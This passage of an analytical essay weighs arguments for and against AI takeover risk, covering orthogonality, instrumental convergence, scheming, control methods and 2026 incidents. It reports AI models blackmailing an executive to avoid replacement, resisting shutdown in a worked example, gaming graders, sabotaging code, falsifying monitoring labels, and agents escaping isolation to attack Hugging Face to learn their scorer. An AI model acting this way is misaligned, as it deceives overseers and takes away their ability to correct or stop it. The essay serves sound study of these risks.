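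He thought taking over the world was one of the problems that are too hard to solve. Programs can practice chess and Go on a perfect simulation, but nobody has a comparable model of human society, whose complexity grows faster than its size. For example, the number of possible pairs is 3 among three people, 15 among six, and 4,950 among a hundred.

Chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow quickly, similarly limit prediction. Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would offset only about ten doublings and extend the forecast by about 20 days. A millionfold improvement would extend it by about 40 days.

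Hanania's readers replied that killing people is easier than controlling them and requires no model of society. A president could order a nuclear strike without understanding the people it would kill. Even in more delicate tasks, they argued, an agent can watch its immediate surroundings and correct its course, as a driver does on the way from Los Angeles to New York. Hanania conceded that complexity theory now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem. Drawing on Pinker's point about experiments, he still made the weaker claim that an AI would need to do real research to work out how to defeat people, which would give them some time.

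How much power AI would gain from greater intelligence depends on what Grace calls headroom, the room for improvement above human performance. Tic-tac-toe has none, and the design of forks has little. Competitive tasks have more, where success depends on beating an opponent rather than on coming close to perfection. Struggles for power are competitive, so an AI would only need to predict events better than the people opposing it. But those people might adapt. Grace illustrates limited headroom with a scenario in which advertising gets much better, but people soon get much better at resisting it. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom but calls the question open.

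The difficulty of taking power also affects whether an AI would try. Hanania suggests that a very intelligent AI might recognize that world domination was too uncertain and settle for making its company more efficient. Grace makes the same point about her own search for romance, where controlling the universe would help but would take far too much effort to be worth pursuing. Instrumental convergence gives an AI some reason to want more power, but it leads to conflict only if taking that power is easy enough.

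### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting and persuasion involve a lot of error that no amount of skill can remove, and that people already perform close to the limit. They made the testable prediction that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest."

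AI can equal trained people without refuting this. It has to do clearly better.

Forecasting results came close to that in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. But Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent tournaments of this kind to exhibition matches. De Neufville is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to play down AI's success. One win could also be partly luck, and the prediction is mainly about teams.

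*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The bot team had trailed by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026.

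The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result. The institute last collected predictions from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in 2024, so it extrapolated to compare them with current AI. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price they were given, so a system could do well on those questions by copying the price.

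Betting results might be better evidence of an advantage. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats a startup founder's story that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the story, but people whose AIs lost money are less likely to share their results at conferences, so one success doesn't show that AIs usually beat the market.

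*AI is Not Normal Technology* called the prediction already on the way to being false when superforecasters were still about 20 percent ahead. That was premature, since AI had only drawn level by December 2026. The reasoning behind the prediction is more open to challenge than the prediction itself. If people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots should stop improving at about their present level. Their performance changed too little between spring and summer to show whether they have.

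AI forecasts could be a source of power even if they were only as accurate as those of human experts, because AI produces them much faster. De Neufville says a language model can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take him a week. A government or a misaligned AI could have thousands of expert-level forecasts instead of a few.

Planning, however, depends on conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if someone took a particular action. An AI trying to gain power would need these more than ordinary forecasts, such as the odds of an election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought it worse than top superforecasters.

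### Persuasion as a test

The prediction about persuasion is harder to check because it concerns actions that harm the person who takes them. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize earlier tests for requiring too little of participants. Some only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 controlled study in which GPT-4, using personalized arguments, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study does not test the prediction. The essay also cites suicides linked to chatbots. These cases are grave, but they don't show whether AI persuades better than a trained person would.

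Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People earned money for correct answers on a quiz while a language model, or a human with a financial incentive to persuade them, argued for a particular answer. The model was more persuasive whether it argued for right answers or wrong ones, and people it steered toward wrong answers earned less. This is some evidence against the prediction. But the stakes were small, the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and the participants were misled about a fact, which is probably much easier than getting someone to do something they know is dangerous.

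An AI might not need superhuman skill to gain influence through persuasion. Hanania's readers also argued that the dictators of the radio age gave millions of people the same speech, whereas an AI could hold a separate conversation with each person.

### Extinction and loss of control

In a September 2026 post, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Gary Marcus objected that nobody has shown how a motive and superintelligence together would produce extinction. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises.

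A common reply is that people can lose without foreseeing how. One of Hanania's readers could not say which moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would play, but could predict that he would win. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a detailed plan. But we can predict Carlsen's victory because we know skill decides chess games and he has won a great many of them. He could not beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe. Marcus wants someone to show whether killing everyone is more like chess or tic-tac-toe.

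Hanania's readers proposed ways an AI could kill everyone, most often with an engineered virus. That makes extinction conceivable, but the AI would still need a reason to kill everyone and not merely push people aside. Its method would have to reach isolated populations and overcome whatever defenses people put up. If the AI wanted to survive, it would also need machines that could run power stations and replace broken chips without human help. The need for experiments and manufacturing would be a major obstacle, especially if all this had to happen by 2030.

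Loss of control requires much less than extinction does, because AI systems that people could no longer correct or shut down might still depend on human workers for decades. Evidence of it would include an AI that kept copies of itself running where its operators could not reach them, or one that an institution depended on too heavily to switch off. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against a confident forecast of extinction but much weaker against the conclusion that people could lose control. After listing gaps in the case for existential risk from AI, Grace still considered the risk a reasonable concern, though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

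People might also hand over power willingly, in which case an AI would not have to overcome most of these obstacles. The American military already uses AI widely, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for all lawful purposes. Grace, however, argues that people do not understand AI systems well enough to trust them, so they may prefer a less capable alternative where trust matters. Competition discourages this caution, since a cautious army or company may fall behind a less cautious rival. After years of relying on AI, an army or company might no longer employ anyone who could do the work, and switching the AI off could become too disruptive even if the AI had never deceived or overpowered anyone.

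## Whether a superhuman AI would have aims that conflict with ours

A very powerful AI could still be safe if it had the aims people intended it to have. Premise 4 is that some AI systems will instead be misaligned. Advocates have traditionally defended this premise with two claims that Bostrom made famous, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. They now also appeal to how companies train AI and to experiments on the resulting models.

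### An assistant that someone plans to switch off

Suppose a company tells an AI assistant to finish a market report by Friday, but a manager plans to switch it off on Wednesday. The assistant values a finished report at 1 and an unfinished one at 0, and cares about nothing else. If it accepts the shutdown, nobody writes the report and the outcome is worth 0. If it resists, it has a 50 percent chance of staying on and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of finishing the report. Resisting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the assistant has a reason to resist even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

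According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence would help the assistant write better reports and find better ways to stay on, but would not by itself make it care what the manager wanted. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, staying on would also help the assistant achieve almost any other goal.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that we don't need a theory about typical goals to conclude that an AI assistant can have an incentive to avoid shutdown. If its task takes time, an early shutdown makes success less likely. But we can't predict what the assistant will do without knowing how strong that incentive is.

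Two changes to the example show how much this matters. Suppose the assistant also dislikes defying the manager, by an amount c. It now resists only if c is below 0.45. Then suppose a second assistant would take over after a shutdown, with an 80 percent chance of finishing the report. Accepting the shutdown is now worth 0.8, while resisting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, minus c, so the assistant accepts if c is above 0.05. If the second assistant were better than the first, resisting would make the report less likely, and the assistant would accept the shutdown even with a c of zero.

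The orthogonality thesis gives us a reason not to assume that a very intelligent AI will be good, but it doesn't show that bad aims are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim that hostile aims are possible and then arguing as if they had shown that such aims are probable. Even the modest claim is ambiguous. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak version, in which each of these combinations is possible in at least one environment. Neither version is specifically about the environments where companies train AI, which are the ones that matter for Premise 4.

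Instrumental convergence also supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Only the third claim describes a catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first two. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

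### The drive to dominate

Pinker has long argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, humans compete for dominance because natural selection favored ancestors who did, and engineers have no reason to build that drive into a machine. He mocks the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination." Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made the same argument in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

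In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, readers replied that Pinker had not engaged with instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the idea with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot has no lust for anything, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. This is a good answer to the claim that AI would need a humanlike drive to be dangerous. The two sides still agree on a lot, since Pinker's view that a system's goals have to come from outside it is close to the orthogonality thesis.

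LeCun made a better objection in an online exchange with Russell that year. He said designers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In the example, they would make sure c was large. This shifts the dispute from what intelligence implies to what designers can achieve, and most of the useful evidence is about the latter.

The coffee argument also applies only to some kinds of system. Grace observes that a machine can tend to bring something about without taking every opportunity to do so, as a perfect maximizer would. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a vast number of fixed responses. It would have no reason to look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, or to become a more consistent maximizer. The goal also has to extend far enough into the future, since someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game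 should not spend the game raising money to invest in better chess.

Companies now run AI agents on tasks that last for hours or days, although in 2022 Grace thought customers might mostly want systems that turned an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. But she also noted that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Customers may want the same from AI, so the demand for agents doesn't show that they want ruthless ones.

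Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written several long reports on the subject, builds some of these limits into the case for concern in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He thinks AI power-seeking becomes a serious worry when a system can plan, has motives that extend over long periods, and faces incentives that make seeking power its best option. He expects the first two conditions to arise by default. The third depends on how easy a takeover would be and how well people can control the system. This position is easier to defend than the claim that any intelligent agent will seek power, but it makes premise 4 depend partly on premises 3 and 5.

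### Whether "intelligence" has two meanings

Pinker thinks intelligence has no bearing on goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think it might have a great deal, if intelligence means everything that human minds can do. They distinguish this general intelligence from instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find good means to a given goal. Their argument runs as follows:

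1. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence.
2. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence.
3. A generally intelligent being can reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so the thesis may be false of general intelligence.
4. Therefore the two claims cannot be combined to show that superintelligent AI threatens humanity.

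Müller and Cannon use game-playing programs to show why instrumental intelligence might not be enough to make an AI dangerous. AlphaZero is far better than any human at chess but poses no threat, because its knowledge is limited to the board. An AI that could outwit humanity would have to understand people, their intentions and their ethical arguments. Müller and Cannon ask why such an AI could think about everything except whether its goal was worth pursuing.

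In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that a superhuman AI could reconsider its goal and still keep it. He asks us to imagine an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paper clips would result. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it would usually keep its goal. It would switch if a stronger AI offered it a mountain of paper clips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paper clip otherwise. All of this reasoning is instrumental, so Häggström concludes that the argument for loss of control needs only one kind of intelligence.

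This answers the charge of ambiguity by showing that an AI could understand ethics perfectly well without caring about it. But Häggström gets this result by assuming an AI with a single final goal that it uses to judge everything else. People have several conflicting goals and often revise one in light of another. When someone asked Häggström why the paper-clip AI couldn't recognize a worthier goal and adopt it, he answered that its goal would then not have been simply to maximize paper clips. That's true, but it doesn't settle whether companies will build AIs with one final goal or several.

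Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, also deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. Even if they are right, they show only that an AI that changed its goal would not be irrational for doing so. The paper-clip AI would still have a reason to avoid changing its goal as long as it wanted paper clips.

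Häggström leaves open the possibility that objective moral truths exist and that a superintelligence might discover them. This would protect people only if knowing these truths were enough to make the AI act on them, and if they favored keeping humanity in charge. Müller and Cannon themselves mention in passing that ending the human species might be the most ethical course of action.

### How far the formal results reach

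In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligence would probably do if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement. The biases he does find are weak, in that they make an option more likely than it would be if the agent picked blindly, but not necessarily more likely than all the alternatives together.

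Like Grace, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the delivery.

Alexander Turner and colleagues had reached a more alarming result in 2021. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can end up in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and gives each a different value. There are 24 ways to assign the four values, and shutdown gets the highest in only six of them. The agent would therefore avoid shutdown in three quarters of the cases, and the share would be higher with more alternatives. Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind for agents that make long sequences of choices, and conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

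Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seizing power over humanity, and that the theorem has little bearing on the second. He also shows that counting states can give absurd results. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent can only do things like count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most agents would go there and stay. Either this easily solves the problem, or a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

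Thorstad's last objection is that we can't judge how likely an agent is to have certain values by counting the possible ways to assign them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can swap the values he gives these outcomes on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up preferring robbery. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes creates more ways to assign values that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. The same might be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training.

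The best reply is *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that, on several versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less, and on some versions more likely.

But Tarsney also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, while the others get about 8 percent each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first option, because it can rule out the only bad one. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives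 it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. So we can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Near-absolute power is different, because it would let almost any agent get almost exactly what it wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to what AI systems will do if they have a good chance of gaining such power than if many rivals hold each other back, as in our world. He adds that one agent can have power without another having less. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would agree to whatever the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

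Thorstad and Gallow are right that the theorems do not establish premise 4. Tarsney rescues a conditional version of it: if an AI could easily take control, and we knew nothing about its aims, it would be strongly tempted to do so. He doesn't claim that we will know nothing about the aims of real AI systems, and he says it is unclear whether aligning them will be hard. He also points out that even a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry.

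### Counting the goals that training could produce

In a 2023 report, Carlsmith applied similar reasoning to training itself. He considered "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training to gain power later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Almost any long-term goal could lead a system to scheme, while a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs more specific goals. So among the possible systems that score well in training, there are more schemers than honest systems, and without other information we should take seriously the possibility that training will produce a schemer. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general pattern as the claim that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

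Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs, and it did well on new pairs too. The counting argument implies that it should have memorized its examples and failed on new ones, because the functions that get those examples right and most other sums wrong vastly outnumber the functions that can add. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that only memorize, but ordinary training does not produce them.

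Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor one. The rule works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. Elsewhere, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we consider only whether something happens or doesn't, every event gets a 50 percent chance.

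In Carlsmith's reply, a man called Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that tells us little about what he eats. Similarly, the fact that training succeeds at addition doesn't show that it will avoid producing schemers. If training succeeds because it favors simple solutions, it might even favor schemers, since a schemer's goal can be very simple. A schemer would also do well on new examples as long as it had reason to behave.

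Belrose and Pope also argue that an AI doesn't contain a goal separate from its behavior. They think it learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people describe some of these patterns as goals. On this view, if training produces good behavior in every situation the AI is likely to meet, there is no hidden aim left to worry about. Carlsmith answers that some goals do explain behavior. For example, he might buy a plane ticket to New York because he wants to be there, and an AI that plans the same way would have goals in the same sense.

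The addition example seriously weakens the counting argument because it shows that a huge majority of possibilities can be almost irrelevant to what training produces. But Belrose and Pope go too far in concluding that very little reason to worry remains. Without the counting argument, we don't know how likely schemers are, which is different from knowing they are unlikely. Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about training would quickly outweigh any argument from counting.

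### What training rewards

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. He said models are learning to game the grading.

Developers cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they measure something that usually goes with it, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a grader likes an answer. Training then strengthens whatever behavior led to a high score. This works as long as doing the job well is the easiest way to score well. But a more capable model can find more ways to score well without doing the job, and its work becomes harder to check. Each time it scores well this way, training makes it more likely to do so again. It could end up with an unintended aim, such as looking good to whoever is checking, which it would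 achieve even better if it controlled the grading.

Thorstad describes an early example in which an agent received a reward for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An agent can also learn the wrong aim when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

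Thorstad thinks these failures are weak evidence about advanced AI, because the systems were so simple. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors to test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this and got a refusal with sensible moral reasons.

Grace is similarly hopeful about how closely AI could learn human values. Some people used to argue that a small omission, such as forgetting that humans dislike boredom, would ruin an AI's values. Grace compares such an omission to a child leaving out the nose when drawing a face from memory. AI trained on photographs almost never makes that mistake, and she suspects that it could learn values about as well as it learns faces. People's values also differ without causing a catastrophe, so an AI's values may not have to match ours exactly, though nobody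 knows how close they need to be.

These are good reasons to doubt that a future AI will misunderstand its instructions as badly as the one in Russell's story, but they don't answer Christiano's argument. An AI can understand exactly what people want and still have learned to do whatever scores well, and understanding its graders better would help it fool them. GPT-4o refused in a conversation, but it may behave differently as an agent. METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face concluded that OpenAI's agents had mainly been trying to learn how their test was scored.

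Christiano's concern is also easier to test than some older arguments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for predicting that trained AI will have alien preferences based on an analogy with evolution, without a theory that data could refute. Researchers can look for cheating during training and count how often it happens, but they can't yet observe whether a habit of cheating on tasks would grow into a wish to take control from people.

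### A staged dilemma

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported an experiment much like the example of the assistant. Researchers had 16 leading models from several developers each act as an agent overseeing email at a fictional company. In the main version, the agent was instructed to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day with a model that had the opposite goals. It also found compromising information about the executive responsible.

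The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The rate was much lower for GPT-4o (15 percent) and Qwen3-235B (9 percent), and Llama 4 Maverick never attempted blackmail until the researchers slightly changed the prompt. Some models acknowledged that their actions were unethical but went ahead anyway, which is a problem for Thorstad's argument from moral understanding.

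Models misbehaved when they faced replacement, when their goal conflicted with the company's, and when both were true, but none did in the control condition, where neither was true. When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more often in the runs where it said the situation was real.

The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models no good option. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody else could help in time. Anthropic says that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them, and that it knew of no case of the harmful behavior in real use. The rates therefore measure what models did when they had to choose between failure and harm, not how often that choice comes up.

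The results fit instrumental convergence less well than they first appear to. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and was to be replaced by a better model with the same priorities, so resisting would not have helped it complete any task. Yet some models misbehaved when the only threat was replacement. They may have come to value their own survival, or they may have been acting out the kind of story in which an AI fights for its life.

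In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute urged caution about research on AI scheming, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers became attached to striking anecdotes and read human meaning into their animals' signs. Later analysis suggested that much of the signing was imitation or a response to trainers' cues. Summerfield and colleagues found similar habits in scheming research, including reliance on anecdotes, a lack of proper controls and clear hypotheses, and a readiness to describe models as if they had human motives.

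The Anthropic study does better than the ape research in some respects, since it had a control condition and repeated the test many times with many models. But critics are right about its language. The researchers wrote of models "intentionally" choosing harm, though the experiment could not show whether the models intended harm or were only playing a part. The Next Web (2026) responds that a company whose AI blackmails someone suffers the same harm either way. That is true of harm today, but the difference matters a great deal for predictions about superhuman AI, because an AI that imitates stories might behave well if it learned from better ones.

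### Training models to behave better

Anthropic tried something like that. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 had misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When it was placed in an unfamiliar role as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports the idea that it was partly playing a character.

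The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the test. This reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over three kinds of scenario. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

They then tried training on examples in which the user, rather than the AI, faced the ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice with no tools and nothing at stake. Misbehavior in the test fell as far as it had with the best of the earlier methods, with about one twenty-eighth as much training text. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's written principles for it, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent. In another experiment,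 training a model on documents about those principles and on fictional stories about AI behaving admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

Models learned something from giving advice that changed how they acted in a situation they had not seen. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that training can only teach an AI to pass particular tests. It also fits Belrose and Pope's view that goals are patterns of behavior, which better examples can reshape.

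But Kutasov and colleagues also found that a good score can easily mislead, because training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from its training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has scored zero on the test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar dilemmas, so its score is weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. Later models were not trained on such dilemmas, but they could have learned about the test from the published study.

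Another study by Anthropic in 2026 describes cases in which leading models from several developers still sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment shows that training can carry over to new situations, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers cannot yet rely on this.

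The most important new situation for premise 4 is one in which an AI could really take control from people, and no developer can safely create that as a test. A staged version would be informative only if the model didn't recognize it as staged. Given the results so far, some misalignment in advanced AI is quite likely, but those results come from models that could not have taken control if they had tried. It is still unknown whether later systems would take control if they could, or whether their aims would be too mild or too scrupulous for that.

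## Whether people could keep a superhuman AI in check

Misaligned AI leads to loss of control only if people fail to notice, correct or contain it in time (premise 5). Skeptics who reject this premise only have to show that people will catch the failures, as they usually do with other dangerous technology, not that AI will have harmless aims. This dispute was mostly hypothetical until 2026, when AI agents got out of several tests and into real computer systems, and the companies responsible published accounts of what had gone wrong.

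### Control by ordinary engineering

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right aims. Most of the methods they recommend come from other kinds of engineering. Auditors can assess a system before release and at intervals afterward. Software can monitor the system as it runs and alert a person when something looks wrong. A fail-safe puts a broken system into a harmless state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set limit. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires.

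Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think either the person would start to approve actions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to trust AI gradually. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips from a store as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paper clips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. Markets and regulators also push companies to make their products safer. The self-driving car company Cruise had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its license and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this pressure worked less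 well on social media, because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators acted slowly.

A deceptive AI might pass early tests by behaving well until it had more power. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and strengthen computer networks and other targets a hostile AI would attack.

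This approach relies on several layers of protection, so that no single layer has to be perfect, but adding layers helps much less if they all have the same weakness. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. But if one dangerous action in twenty is of a kind that all three miss, at least fifty in a thousand get through.

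Some of the layers would be AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using language models to judge whether a proposed action is safe, and simpler, more reliable systems to supervise more capable ones. For this to work, the supervisor must understand what the other system is doing, and must not share its faults or cooperate with it. An intelligence explosion would make that understanding harder to achieve, because the newest systems could soon be far ahead of any that people have had time to test and trust.

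Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of very fast progress and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to find and fix faults. They also think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed at which researchers improve it matters less. But during an intelligence explosion, a company would be using its most capable systems for important internal work before any customer or regulator had seen them.

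### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for a different kind of optimism in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could become overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours by using each improvement to find the next. He pointed to human evolution, in which modest changes to the brain gave our ancestors abilities that no other ape could match.

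Hanson relied on economic history. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory took over the world, because others copied the innovators or traded with them. He also thought a capable mind needed a vast number of separate pieces of knowledge, which many teams would gather over time and no single insight could replace. He therefore expected many competing AI systems, with none far ahead of the rest.

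AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Progress has required enormous amounts of data and computing power, and several companies have models of similar ability. However, Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI can do AI research, so slower progress before then doesn't refute it. A three-month lead matters little if rivals can copy most of the leader's work in that time. But if AI progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Rivals could use AI to catch up faster too, but only if they could find out what the leader was doing.

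Competition among AI systems would also protect people only from domination by a single system. Many systems could keep one another in check and still leave people with little influence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk, like Cotra, works at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control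 AI systems that might be misaligned.

The agents were trying to pass their test, and part of it may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

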